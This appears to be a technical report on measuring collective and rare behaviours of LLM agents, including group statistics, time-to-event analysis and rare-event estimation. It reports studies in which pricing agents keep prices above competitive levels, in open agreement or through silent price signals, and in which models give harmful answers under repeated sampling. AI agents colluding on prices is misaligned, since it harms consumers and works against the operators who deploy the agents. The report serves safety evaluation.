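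Hierarchical models need a reasonable number of conditions. With ten, the estimated standard deviation between conditions is uncertain by about a quarter in either direction, and with three the estimate is very unreliable. Conditions can also be clustered, just as agents are within a run. Ten wordings tested on each of three LLMs make 30 conditions, but the sample size is only three for predicting how a fourth LLM will behave.

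### Pricing agents across prompts, models and markets

Price collusion is one of the few collective behaviours that several groups have studied under many conditions. Fish and colleagues ran their main experiment 42 times and then changed one or two features at a time. Their results come from the last 50 of each run's 300 periods.

| Variation | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment with GPT-4, two prompts | 42 | Prices above the competitive level with both prompts, higher with the profit prompt |
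| Demand that fluctuates at random, two prompts | 42 | Much the same |
| One firm with a better product, two prompts | 24 | Both firms above the competitive level |
| One agent with each prompt | 21 | Both above the competitive level |
| Prompt that prefers earlier profit | 12 | Average price 1.69, as with the undercutting prompt |
| GPT-5.2 with the profit prompt | 21 | Average price 1.79, median 1.72 |

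For comparison, the competitive price is 1.47, and a monopolist who owned both firms would charge 1.92. These 162 runs are strong evidence that the result does not depend on one particular set-up. The prompts did not work by teaching the agents economics. When Fish and colleagues asked fresh agents whether undercutting a rival typically increases sales, agents with either prompt said yes all 20 times.

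However, the newer model, GPT-5.2, ran only with the prompt that had led to the higher prices. In Garra's replication, both prompts led to prices above the competitive level with GPT-4. With DeepSeek-V3.1, only the profit prompt did, while the average price with the undercutting prompt was slightly below that level. The table doesn't show which of these two models GPT-5.2 resembles.

The counts of 16 and 6 out of 21 also need a baseline. Garra counted any price above the competitive level, however small the excess. Two agents that aimed for the competitive price and missed at random would end above it in about half the runs. Such errors would not easily explain 16 in 21 (p = 2.7%), but 6 in 21 is no evidence of collusion.

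Keppo and colleagues varied the agents and the information they had, and ran each set-up ten times. Except where noted, the agents were "patient" copies of a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

| Set-up | Average price (standard deviation) | Reported price lift | Lift adjusted for number of sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | $1.80 (0.03) | 22% | 22% |
| Two short-sighted agents | $1.47 (0.01) | 0% | 0% |
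| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 (0.02) | 10% | 10% |
| One agent cannot see its rival's prices | $1.58 (0.01) | 7% | 7% |
| Larger model against smaller model | $1.78 (0.01) | 21% | 21% |
| Against a fixed Q-learning algorithm | $1.51 (0.02) | 2% | 2% |
| Against a Q-learning algorithm that keeps learning | $1.58 (0.04) | 8% | 8% |
| Three patient agents | $2.00 (0.02) | 36% | 46% |
| Four patient agents | $1.63 (0.01) | 11% | 23% |
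| Five patient agents | $1.51 (0.06) | 3% | 15% |

Q-learning is an older technique in which a program learns prices by trial and error. The smaller model had 14 billion parameters. Mismatched agents took 458 periods to settle, compared with 195 for equal models, but the mismatch didn't lower the price much.

The last column corrects for a problem with the reported figures. Keppo and colleagues compared every group with $1.47, which is the competitive price for two sellers. Competition among more sellers would push prices lower, and the standard formula for this market gives $1.37 for three, $1.33 for four and $1.31 for five. Measured against those prices, five sellers had not nearly returned to competition, as the reported 3% suggests, but were still charging about 15% too much. Three sellers charged exactly what a monopolist owning all three firms would have charged. (The section on group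 dynamics discusses why effects can rise and then fall with group size.)

Runs of the same set-up gave very similar results. In a sample of ten, no value can lie more than about three standard deviations from the average, so all ten pairs of patient agents must have ended above $1.70. If the event is a price at least 15% above the competitive level, it occurred in all ten runs, and the exact 95% interval for its rate is 69% to 100%. The adjusted lifts varied more between set-ups, with a standard deviation of about 13 points, than between runs, where it was about 2 points. If the ten set-ups were a random sample, running each one ten times instead of once would have reduced the standard error of the average lift only from 4.30 to 4.26 points. Repetition improved precision even less in this multi-agent system than in the single-model tests of Zhou and colleagues.

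Keppo's set-ups show that an agent's view of its rival matters, but they don't show which part of a deployment is responsible when several parts change together. Bichler and colleagues altered parts of Fish and colleagues' design separately, running each variation five times. Prices stayed high when the agent had to choose from 21 fixed prices or give a set of probabilities instead of a price. Hiding the rival's price and replacing the raw market record with summaries lowered prices the most, and combining the two kept them low. With raw records and visible prices, 96% to 99% of the agents' notes discussed the rival, compared with 3% to 6% with summaries and hidden prices. Individual runs varied widely when information was restricted, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

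"Number of sellers" is too vague a description of a condition, because the effect of an extra seller depends on what that seller does. In the experiment by Keppo and colleagues, the third seller was another patient agent, and adding it raised prices to the monopoly level. Garra added a third seller that drew random prices close to the two-seller competitive price, and in all 14 runs the two agents ended below the competitive level for that market.

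Instructions against collusion also had contrasting results. In Garra's runs with the profit prompt, prices stayed above the competitive level in six of seven runs despite a warning about a regulator. Keppo and colleagues explicitly told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion and ran each set-up five times. In three of four set-ups, prices fell almost to cost, nearly 30% below the competitive level. The model and the wording both differed between the studies, so the cause of the contrast is unknown. A 2 × 2 experiment could help identify the cause by testing both instructions on both models.

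### Systematic, but how widespread?

The evidence supports calling high prices systematic when the prompts ask for long-run profit, every agent sees its rival's prices in detail, there are few sellers, and the instructions neither encourage undercutting nor forbid collusion. Under these conditions, average prices ended well above the competitive level with GPT-4, GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini and two DeepSeek models. Fish and colleagues report that their later work found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in Claude and Gemini models. Incompetence is an unlikely explanation, at least for DeepSeek-R1, because two short-sighted copies of it settled within a cent of the competitive price in the same market.

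High prices are widespread across the ten set-ups tested by Keppo and colleagues if a 5% overcharge counts as high, but not if the threshold is 20%. The average adjusted lift exceeds 5% in eight set-ups, 10% in five (with a sixth just short of it) and 20% in four. The set-ups were not meant to represent real markets. Keppo and colleagues chose most of the variations because theory suggested they would weaken collusion, and a set of typical deployments might contain more identical pairs or hardly any.

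The results from the ten set-ups are also a poor guide to other set-ups. If the ten are treated as a random sample, the 95% prediction interval for the lift in a new set-up is −17% to 47%, too wide to be of much use. Keppo and colleagues then repeated four of the set-ups with GPT-5-mini and ordinary prompts. Two of the four results fell outside the interval, at 57% for patient agents and −29% for short-sighted ones. All ten original set-ups had used DeepSeek-R1, so their results could not show how much models differ.

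The market studies as a group have the same weakness. Fish and colleagues, Keppo and colleagues, and Garra all used the same demand formula, with nearly always the same parameters, taken from a 2020 study of Q-learning. That is why the competitive price is 1.47 in all three. This makes the studies easy to compare, but their hundreds of runs cover little more than a single market.

A few experiments departed from the standard market. Bichler and colleagues found that agents could also keep prices high when selling identical goods, where undercutting by a cent wins every customer. Fish and colleagues also did 24 runs of an auction experiment, in each of which two agents bid against each other 300 times for an item worth the same to both. When told in the prompt that low bids mean higher profits, the agents kept their bids low and earned 11.5% of the item's value on average. When told that high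 bids win more often, they bid almost the full value and earned 0.6%. The behaviour can therefore appear outside the standard market, and it is still sensitive to the prompt's wording there.

There are still few measurements of how much collusion rates differ between markets. An experiment could draw 20 markets at random, with different costs, customers and numbers of sellers, and run each five times. That would take 100 runs, as many as the main experiments of Keppo and colleagues, and would show far more about how widespread price collusion is than another 100 runs in the market where the competitive price is 1.47.

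## Group dynamics that make averages misleading

Agents in a group respond to one another, so a small early lead for one option can grow until almost all of them have chosen it. If chance decides which option gets that lead, identical set-ups can end in opposite states. Researchers call this path dependence, because the result depends on what happened during the run as well as on the set-up.

Suppose 50 agents choose between two suppliers. In half of the runs, 46 agents end up with supplier A, and in the other half, 46 end up with supplier B. Each supplier gets 25 agents on average, which looks like a balanced market, even though every run ends in a near-monopoly.

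### When a majority feeds itself

De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, measured this kind of feedback in nine language models. Each agent in a group supported one of two opinions, such as "renewable energy" or "fossil fuels". At each step, the experimenters picked one agent at random, showed it a list of the others' opinions and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agents had no memory, even of their own last answer, and the prompt gave them no reason to agree with anyone. If $N_a$ of the $N$ agents support opinion $a$ and $N_b$ support opinion $b$, the state of the group is

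$$m = \frac{N_a - N_b}{N},$$

which is 1 when everyone supports $a$, 0 for an even split and −1 when everyone supports $b$. For almost all of the models and 100 pairs of opinions, the probability that an agent chose $a$ closely followed

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\{\tanh[\beta(m+h)] + 1\}.$$

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. The majority force $\beta$ measures how strongly agents follow the majority. When $\beta$ is zero, they choose at random. The bias $h$ is their own preference, and positive values favour $a$. An agent with a bias of 0.2 that sees an even split behaves like an unbiased agent that sees a 60–40 split in favour of $a$.

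A majority tends to grow when the chance that the next agent joins it is higher than its current share. In a group of unbiased agents ($h = 0$) split 60–40, the next agent joins the majority 58% of the time at $\beta = 0.8$, so the majority tends to shrink. At $\beta = 1.5$, the next agent joins it 65% of the time, so it tends to grow. If all the agents in a large group answered at once in each round, the majority at $\beta = 1.5$ would grow from 60% to 65%, 71%, 77% and then 84%.

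The group stops drifting when the agents' average answer matches its current state, which for unbiased agents means

$$m = \tanh(\beta m).$$

At $\beta = 0.8$, the only solution is an even split. Two more solutions appear once $\beta$ exceeds 1. At $\beta = 1.5$, they are $m = 0.86$ and $m = -0.86$, each a 93-to-7 split. The even split still solves the equation, but it is unstable because any small majority grows.

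For runs that start evenly split, the average of $m$ is zero at both values of $\beta$, even though the groups behave very differently. Adding agents to each run does little to improve the estimate of this average. At $\beta = 1.5$, the intraclass correlation is about 0.74, so 50 agents in one run provide as much information about the average as 1.3 independent agents would.

A strong enough bias leaves only one stable outcome. Both outcomes survive if $\beta > 1$ and

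$$|h| < \sqrt{1 - \tfrac{1}{\beta}} - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\text{artanh}\sqrt{1 - \tfrac{1}{\beta}},$$

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. At $\beta = 1.5$, the limit is 0.14, which describes agents that choose their favourite 60% of the time when the others are evenly split. At $\beta = 3$, the limit is 0.43, and the corresponding figure is 93%. Strong conformity can therefore hold a group in a state that nearly every member would reject if the others were evenly divided.

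### The starting point is part of the condition

De Marzo and colleagues ran groups of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents that chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". They ran each of seven starting splits 25 times. From an even start, the groups consistently moved to "gender self-identification". When 70% of agents started with "biological sex classification", some runs went to one option and some to the other. When 90% started with it, nearly all runs ended with it.

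The rate at which groups end with "biological sex classification" can thus be close to 0% or close to 100%, with the same model, prompt and group size. To interpret such an experiment, readers need to know where the runs started and how many ended near each outcome.

Some groups had only one stable outcome. The same model always settled on "renewable energy" over "fossil fuels", whatever the starting split, and Llama 3.1 8B always settled on "gender self-identification". From the fitted values of $\beta$ and $h$, De Marzo and colleagues estimate that two outcomes are possible for more than 60% of opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% with GPT-5 mini. They checked the formula by starting groups at a 95–5 split against their preferred opinion, using 20 opinion pairs per model and ten runs per pair. The formula correctly separated the pairs where groups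 stayed with the initial majority from those where groups returned to their preferred opinion.

Temporary influence can also have lasting effects. When the experimenters added 35 agents that never changed their opinion to a group of 50 and later removed them, the group kept its new opinion on the gender question. On the energy question, even 225 such agents had no lasting effect. An investigator who examined only the current agents and their prompts would not find out why the group held its new opinion on gender.

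"Misalignment" in this study means that a group ends up against its usual preference, which need not be harmful. The agents saw only labels, without arguments or evidence, so agents with a real task might be harder to sway. When the introduction to the prompt changed, the curve stayed S-shaped, but an opinion pair could go from two stable outcomes to one, or the reverse.

### Larger groups can be more predictable

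If agents have even a slight preference, luck matters less as the group grows. Suppose each agent independently starts with option A 55% of the time, and the option with the early majority always wins. Option A then wins 59% of runs with five agents, 76% with 51 and 99% with 501.

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found that groups can become predictable even when individual agents have no initial preference. In their coordination game, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words at the same time. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent remembers its last five interactions, and its prompt does not mention a wider group, so any group-wide agreement has to emerge from these paired interactions.

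The study covered four models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B) and 11 pairs of words, with 1,000 runs for each combination and group size. A run lasted up to 1,000 rounds, each with as many interactions as there were agents. Because calling a language model for every choice would have been extremely expensive, the researchers recorded how likely each model was to pick each word for each of the 1,365 possible memories, then simulated agents that drew words with those probabilities. The preprint of the same title by Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) compares this shortcut with real model calls in three cases. The results match closely, though the checks used only 20 or 50 runs per group size.

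Individual GPT-4o agents had no initial preference between "White" and "African". Groups of three agreed on "African" in 60% of runs, groups of ten in 72%, groups of 100 in 98%, and groups of 1,000 in practically all. The group's preference came from how agents reacted to the choices they remembered, so testing agents with empty memories could not reveal it.

Group size can reverse the agents' preference. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to agree on "gay". A researcher who tested five agents would have predicted the wrong word for larger groups.

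Above a critical group size, every run that reached agreement settled on the same word. That size was two agents for Llama with "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for QwQ-32B with "Black" and "White", so a group large enough to show this effect for one model and task may be too small for another. Large Llama groups were also less likely to agree at all when the words were "old" and "young" or "less" and "more".

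The outcome was predictable partly because all runs started with empty memories. Flint and colleagues calculate that for many models and word pairs, agreement on either word is stable once a group has reached it. A large group with a different history could therefore settle on the other word, even though adding agents removes the luck of the early rounds.

### Debates that settle on a bias

Developers often have agents debate in the hope of better decisions. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Okawa, ICML 2026) tested whether debate can also strengthen a bias. Ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents each proposed how to invest $10,000, then read the others' proposals and revised their own, for seven rounds. Okawa ran this 50 times and measured how much of the money went into US stocks. To test whether agents favour their own model's work, Okawa also had six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4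 judge 148 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair written by each model.

At sampling temperatures below 0.5, the groups settled on a biased answer within one or two rounds, and their decisions were worse. Higher temperatures made them less likely to lock in the bias of the first round. Okawa explains this with a model like that of De Marzo and colleagues, in which a group locks in when roughly

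$$\frac{\lambda \rho N}{T} \gtrsim 1.$$

Here $\lambda$ is how strongly each agent conforms, $\rho$ is the share of other agents it can see, $N$ is the number of agents and $T$ is the temperature. In groups of about ten, the change is gradual, with no sharp tipping point.

The formula fits Okawa's experiments with up to 11 agents fairly well, but extending it to larger groups would be risky because it makes the majority force proportional to the number of agents. When De Marzo and colleagues measured agents' responses in groups of 20 to 500, the majority force stayed about the same or rose slightly. This suggests that the agents responded to what proportion of the group held each opinion, not how many did.

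The two studies also differ on the effect of temperature. Okawa's formula implies that raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the majority force to a fifth, but De Marzo and colleagues found hardly any change over that range in Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 32B. This is possibly because they shuffled the list and gave the agents new random names at every step, so much of the randomness may have come from the prompt rather than from sampling.

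Okawa also reports that mixing different models weakens biased consensus. In groups of three copies of one model, the average final value of $m$ ranged from −0.7 to 0.5 as Okawa varied a built-in push towards one option. In mixed groups it ranged from −0.5 to 0.2. But a group of three can only end at $m = \pm 1$ (unanimous) or $m = \pm 1/3$ (two against one), so no single group could have ended at 0.2, which is an average over 20 runs. An average closer to zero could mean that more groups disagreed internally, or that groups were unanimous just as often but were divided more evenly between the two options. The number of groups that ended in each state would show which happened.

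Mixing agents with different temperatures had a smaller effect. In the investment task, the bias measure was 0.898 for the mixed group and 0.918 for a group at a temperature of 1.5. If the reported margins are standard errors, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.046 to 0.007, so mixing may have had no benefit.

### From five agents to five hundred

A larger group gives an event more chances to occur. If each agent independently has a 1% chance of leaking a password during a run, at least one leak occurs in 5% of runs with five agents and in 99% of runs with 500 agents.

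Other events need everyone to take part, which becomes harder as the group grows. Suppose that each agent has a 10% chance of proposing a price-fixing deal, and that the deal works only if all the other agents accept, which each does with a probability of 90%. For $n$ agents, the rate is

$$(1 - 0.9^n) \times 0.9^{n-1}.$$

This gives 17% with two agents, 28% with seven, 12% with 20 and less than 1% with 50. More agents make a proposal more likely but unanimous acceptance less likely, so the rate rises and then falls. Something similar may explain why prices in the pricing experiments rose when a third seller was added but fell as more joined. A researcher who tested only groups of two and 20 would miss the peak.

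Size also affects how long a group stays in one state. A chance run of choices can eventually move a finite group from one stable outcome to the other. In the model with $\beta = 1.5$ and no bias, doubling the group from 50 to 100 agents makes the wait for such a switch roughly 300 times as long. Groups of five would switch often and a group of 500 would in practice never do so, which means a test with five agents could miss the danger that a large group gets stuck.

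Incentives can change with group size too. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, built a test suite around three social dilemmas, games in which each player's best choice is bad for the group. Depending on the game, players decide whether to contribute to a public good, whether to help prevent a disaster when success requires enough contributors, or how much to take from a shared resource that regrows. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote strategies under "selfish" or "collective" instructions and turned them into code. The resulting 9,216 programs could play in large groups without further calls to a language model.

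The researchers tested groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 programs, drawing 200 random groups for each mix of selfish and collective strategies. They scored welfare from 0% for the worst possible total payoff to 100% for the best. In the shared-resource game, Gemini's strategies did well in groups of four, whatever the mix, but in groups of 64, even those written under collective instructions reached only 50% welfare.

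Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of users with higher payoffs. They ran the simulation 100 times for each game, with users' programs playing in groups of 4 or 64.

| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public good | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
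| Disaster prevention | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

The runs behind these averages did not split between two opposite outcomes. If 65 public-good runs had reached full welfare and 35 had reached none, the standard error would be about 5 percentage points, but the reported standard error is 1 point.

The drop in the public-good game occurs partly because players have less incentive to contribute in larger groups. A player who contributes one unit gets back $2/n$ units in a group of $n$, and so loses 0.5 units in a group of four and 0.97 in a group of 64. Many real shared resources work this way, but it means the experiment changed the incentive along with the number of players. The programs also could not communicate or rewrite their strategies during play, as live agents might.

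Willis et al. and Flint et al. both studied large groups by replacing live agents with a cheaper substitute. An operator who plans to deploy 500 agents could use the same approach to test several group sizes, then check a few of the results with live agents. If that isn't possible, a rate measured with five agents should be reported only for groups of that size.

### How the length of a run changes the rate

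If an event has the same probability $q$ of starting in every round, the probability that it occurs within $t$ rounds is

$$1 - (1 - q)^t.$$

An event with a 1% chance per round has about a 10% chance of happening at least once in 10 rounds and a 95% chance in 300. A 10-round study could therefore find the event uncommon and a 300-round study could find it almost certain, even though the agents behave identically in both.

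Time-to-event analysis, which medical researchers use to study survival, records both whether an event happens and when it first happens. Its central quantity is the hazard, the probability that the event occurs in a given round if it has not occurred before. A run that ends without the event is called "censored", because the event might still have happened if the run had continued.

The Kaplan–Meier method uses censored runs for as long as they last. If $d_i$ of the $n_i$ runs still under observation show the event in round $t_i$, the estimated probability of getting past round $t$ without it is

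$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right).$$

Suppose that a researcher starts ten runs of 100 rounds. One shows the event in round 10, and two crash in round 20. Of the seven that remain, one shows the event in round 40 and another in round 70. The estimate is

$$S(100) = \frac{9}{10} \times \frac{6}{7} \times \frac{5}{6} = 0.64,$$

so about 36% of runs would show the event within 100 rounds. Counting the crashed runs as clean would give 30%, and leaving them out would give 37.5%.

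The method assumes that runs which stop early were no more or less likely to show the event later than runs that continued. This assumption fails if long secret negotiations fill up the agents' memory and crash the software, or if the agents' own behaviour ends the run, as in the Emergence World town where everyone died within about four days.

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, applied these methods to 84,540 records of agents in a version of the marshmallow test. At each of 20 steps, an agent could claim a small reward and stop, or keep waiting for a larger one. About 6% claimed the small reward at the first step. After that, an average of less than 1% of the agents still waiting claimed it at each step. If the first-step rate had continued, 72% would have claimed it by the end, but only about 17% did.

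The pattern also differed between models. The hazard was nearly flat for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, highest at the start for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and high both early and late for Llama 3.1 8B. Letting agents see what others had done made almost no difference to how often they gave in, so these patterns are not evidence of a collective failure. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) also reports a changing hazard, in conversations designed to make a single model contradict itself.

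The overall hazard can fall over time even if no agent becomes safer. If half of the runs have a 20% hazard in every round and the other half have none, the overall hazard is 10% in the first round but about 2% by the eleventh, because the event has already occurred in most of the risky runs. Separate curves for each condition would reveal this. Bogdanov and colleagues found large differences between conditions, with the odds of claiming the reward at a given step almost nine times as high for agents playing a child as for those playing an adult.

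The hazard can also rise, for example as agents accumulate memories of one another. If it starts at 0.1% in the first round and rises by 0.1 percentage points each round, about 5% of runs show the event within 10 rounds. Applying the average hazard of those 10 rounds to all 50 rounds predicts that 24% of runs will show the event, but the true figure is 73% because the hazard keeps rising.

*The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how much memory can affect cooperation. Groups of two or three agents played four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds, with the number of past rounds they could see limited to between zero and 80. Longer memory reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92.1% of the time when it could see two rounds and 20.6% when it could see 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation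 stayed at 95% or higher whatever the limit.

The content of the memory mattered more than its length. When the experimenters replaced the real history with an equally long record of cooperation, cooperation largely recovered. Liu and colleagues suggest that one defection can provoke retaliation, which then stays in memory for many rounds and provokes more. This is another form of path dependence. Results varied more between runs when memories were long, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout, but three runs per setting are too few to tell whether the runs formed separate clusters.

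The study compared memory limits and did not estimate a hazard for each round, but it implies that a test can be too short. Agents that can recall 80 rounds never fill their memory in a 10-round test, so the test cannot show how they will behave once their memory is full.

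## Behaviours too rare to appear in the trials

An event that occurs in one run in 100,000 has only a 1% chance of appearing in 1,000 trials, but an operator who runs the same system a million times should expect to see it ten times. If 1,000 trials produce no such event, the rule of three excludes only rates above 0.3%, at 95% confidence, and a 0.3% rate would mean 3,000 events in a million runs.

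Single models already show this gap between tests and heavy use. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models trained to refuse harmful requests on 313 such requests. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them when it answered each once, always choosing the most likely token. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

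### When failures arrive together

Ten events in a million runs is an average. If runs fail independently, the actual count will be between 4 and 17 about 97% of the time. But systems that share a model can fail at the same time for the same reason. Reid and colleagues call this "monoculture collapse", where agents built on similar models tend to share weaknesses and fail on the same inputs.

Suppose an operator does a million runs a month, and each month has a 1% chance of a faulty model update that makes agents collude in one run in 1,000. Without the update, they never collude. The average is ten events a month, but 99 months in 100 have none and the other has about 1,000. The standard deviation of the monthly count is about 100, compared with 3 if runs were independent with the same average, even though the intraclass correlation is only 0.001. Someone who tested the system in an ordinary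 month would find no collusion, however many runs they did.

### Forecasting from the riskiest inputs

A failure can be rare because few inputs provoke it, or because a given input provokes it only occasionally. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the second kind of rarity to predict the first. It defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that a model's response to that query shows the behaviour. In this report's terms, the elicitation probability is a rate, and the query is part of the condition. Even when this probability is too small for the behaviour to show up in a few responses, it can indicate which queries are the most dangerous.

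The method looks at how the highest elicitation probability grows as the number of queries increases. For an elicitation probability $p$, the score

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

rises with $p$. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above $\psi$ eventually falls along a straight line. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in a test set. If $Q(n)$ is the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds, the line implies a power law,

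$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k},$$

where the fitted line determines $C$ and $k$.

In this invented example, $-\ln Q(n)$ halves each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

| Queries | $-\ln Q(n)$ | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 2 in a billion |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.005% |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.7% |
| 100,000 | 2.5 | 8% |

A developer who tried 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly see no failure. By measuring the elicitation probabilities instead, the developer could predict that a deployment with 100,000 queries would include a query that fails about 8% of the time.

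Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on Claude models, mainly by calculating how likely a model was to produce a specific piece of harmful text about dangerous substances. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000.

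The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high. The tests never extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude, and they assumed that the deployment would receive the same kinds of queries as the test.

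The method takes little compute when the behaviour is a specific text, because researchers can calculate the elicitation probability directly from the model's token probabilities. For broader behaviours, Jones and colleagues had to sample 100 to 500 responses per query. A multi-agent version would need many complete runs for each condition. With 100 runs for each of 1,000 conditions, an experiment as slow as Keppo and colleagues' would take about 255 years on their equipment.

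Groups can also have tipping points, which the fitted line may miss because it assumes that the trend under less dangerous conditions continues under more dangerous ones. In the opinion experiments by De Marzo and colleagues, a second stable outcome appeared only when conformity passed a threshold, so a trend fitted below that threshold might not predict it.

### Sampling where the event is common

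Importance sampling estimates a rare event's rate by studying a substitute system in which the event is common, then correcting for the difference. Each run of the substitute produces a transcript $y$. If the original system would produce it with probability $p(y)$ and the substitute with probability $q(y)$, the estimated rate from $N$ runs is

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{p(y_i)}{q(y_i)}\,E(y_i),$$

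where $E(y_i)$ is 1 if the run shows the event and 0 otherwise. A transcript that is 500 times as likely under the substitute counts as one five-hundredth of an event.

Suppose two pricing agents agree to fix prices in 0.1% of runs, while a substitute pair does so in 50%. If every price-fixing transcript is 500 times as likely under the substitute, each has a weight of 0.002. In 100 runs of the substitute, about 50 will show price-fixing, so the estimated rate for the original pair is $50 \times 0.002/100 = 0.1\%$. In 100 runs of the original pair, the chance of seeing no price-fixing is 90%.

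Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, derive a variance formula that shows what makes a good substitute. In a slightly different form, it gives the standard error as a fraction of the true rate:

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-r+c^2}{rN}}.$$

Here $r$ is the event's rate in the substitute, and $c$ is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean, both calculated over runs with the event. In the example, $r$ is 0.5, $c$ is zero and the error is 10%. Direct sampling would need almost 100,000 runs to be as precise.

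The danger is that the substitute rarely produces the event in some of the ways the original system does. Suppose the original agents fix prices by open agreement in 0.04% of runs and through silent price signals in 0.06%. The substitute agents agree openly in 50% of runs but use silent signals in only 0.001%. A run with open agreement then has a weight of 0.0008, and a run with silent signals has a weight of 60.

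In 999 experiments out of 1,000, each with 100 runs, no silent case appears and the estimate is about 0.04%, less than half the true rate. In the remaining experiment, a silent case appears and the estimate is 60%. These estimates average out to exactly 0.1%, so the method is unbiased, but someone who does the experiment once will almost always get an estimate that is too low. They will also underestimate the error, because the weights are all equal when no silent case appears. The formula then suggests an error of 10%, when the true standard error is 19 times the rate itself. If the substitute never used silent signals, even the average would be wrong.

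A partial safeguard is to do a tenth of the runs with the original system and use the mixture's probabilities as $q$. No weight can then exceed 10, which prevents the jump to 60%. But silent agreements will still be missing from most experiments of this size.

Importance sampling has worked well in tests on single models. Angell and colleagues matched direct estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Yang and colleagues studied much rarer events whose true probability they could establish independently, such as a particular token appearing in the output. For events rarer than one in ten million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting the work of building the substitute. With GPT-2, 128 samples were typically enough for 95% of repeated estimates to fall within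 a factor of about 16 of the true value. However, their larger model had only 2.6 billion parameters.

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) look for unusual stories by repeatedly cutting a story partway through and having the model write a new ending. Yang and colleagues tried this method on their own set of events, and it found none of the events rarer than about one in 100,000. They attribute this to the method's small edits, which seldom lead to a very different kind of text.

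Estimates that need less compute also make it possible to compare many versions of an input. Angell and colleagues estimated that Llama 3.1 8B would give a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes about once in eight million attempts. For the worst of 25 ordinary paraphrases, they estimated 28%. Their check used 10,000 direct samples, too few to confirm a rate of one in eight million, but the contrast shows that a very low rate for one wording may be a poor guide to the rate for another.

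### Splitting a rare path into stages

Splitting breaks an unlikely event into a series of likelier steps. Suppose that two agents fix prices only if one proposes it, the other agrees, both raise their prices and neither undercuts the other before the end. If each stage has a 10% chance of following the previous one, the overall rate is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.0001,$$

or one in 10,000.

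A researcher can start 1,000 runs and save the complete state of each of the roughly 100 that reach a proposal. Continuing from copies of those states gives 1,000 new runs, of which about 100 reach an agreement, and two more rounds repeat the process. After these four rounds of 1,000 partial runs, the estimated rate has a relative standard error of about 19% if the runs are independent. With 4,000 full runs, there is a 67% chance of never seeing the event. The error of the splitting estimate will be larger than 19%, because copies of one saved state share a history. If all the later runs descend from only a few of the original ones, the estimate depends heavily on those few.

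*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in theory, splitting needs about 100,000 samples for an event with a probability of one in 100,000, compared with ten million for direct sampling. To achieve this reduction, the researcher needs a way to recognise which unfinished runs are heading towards the event.

That proved difficult in Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They had a small model write stories and estimated how often a story became toxic, which happened about once in 80,000 attempts. At regular points, the method sorts the unfinished stories into groups and copies or drops some so that each group has about the same number of stories. It also adjusts the stories' weights so that each group's total probability stays the same. The estimate is therefore right on average however the researcher forms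 the groups, but bad groups make it very noisy.

When Liu and colleagues grouped stories by how toxic they were so far, the method needed 2.6 times as many samples as direct sampling, because a story's ending is hard to predict from its opening. Random groups did worse, and 91% of those estimates were zero. The best version grouped stories by the model's internal state at first and by toxicity later, and it was about twice as efficient as direct sampling, far short of a factor of 100.

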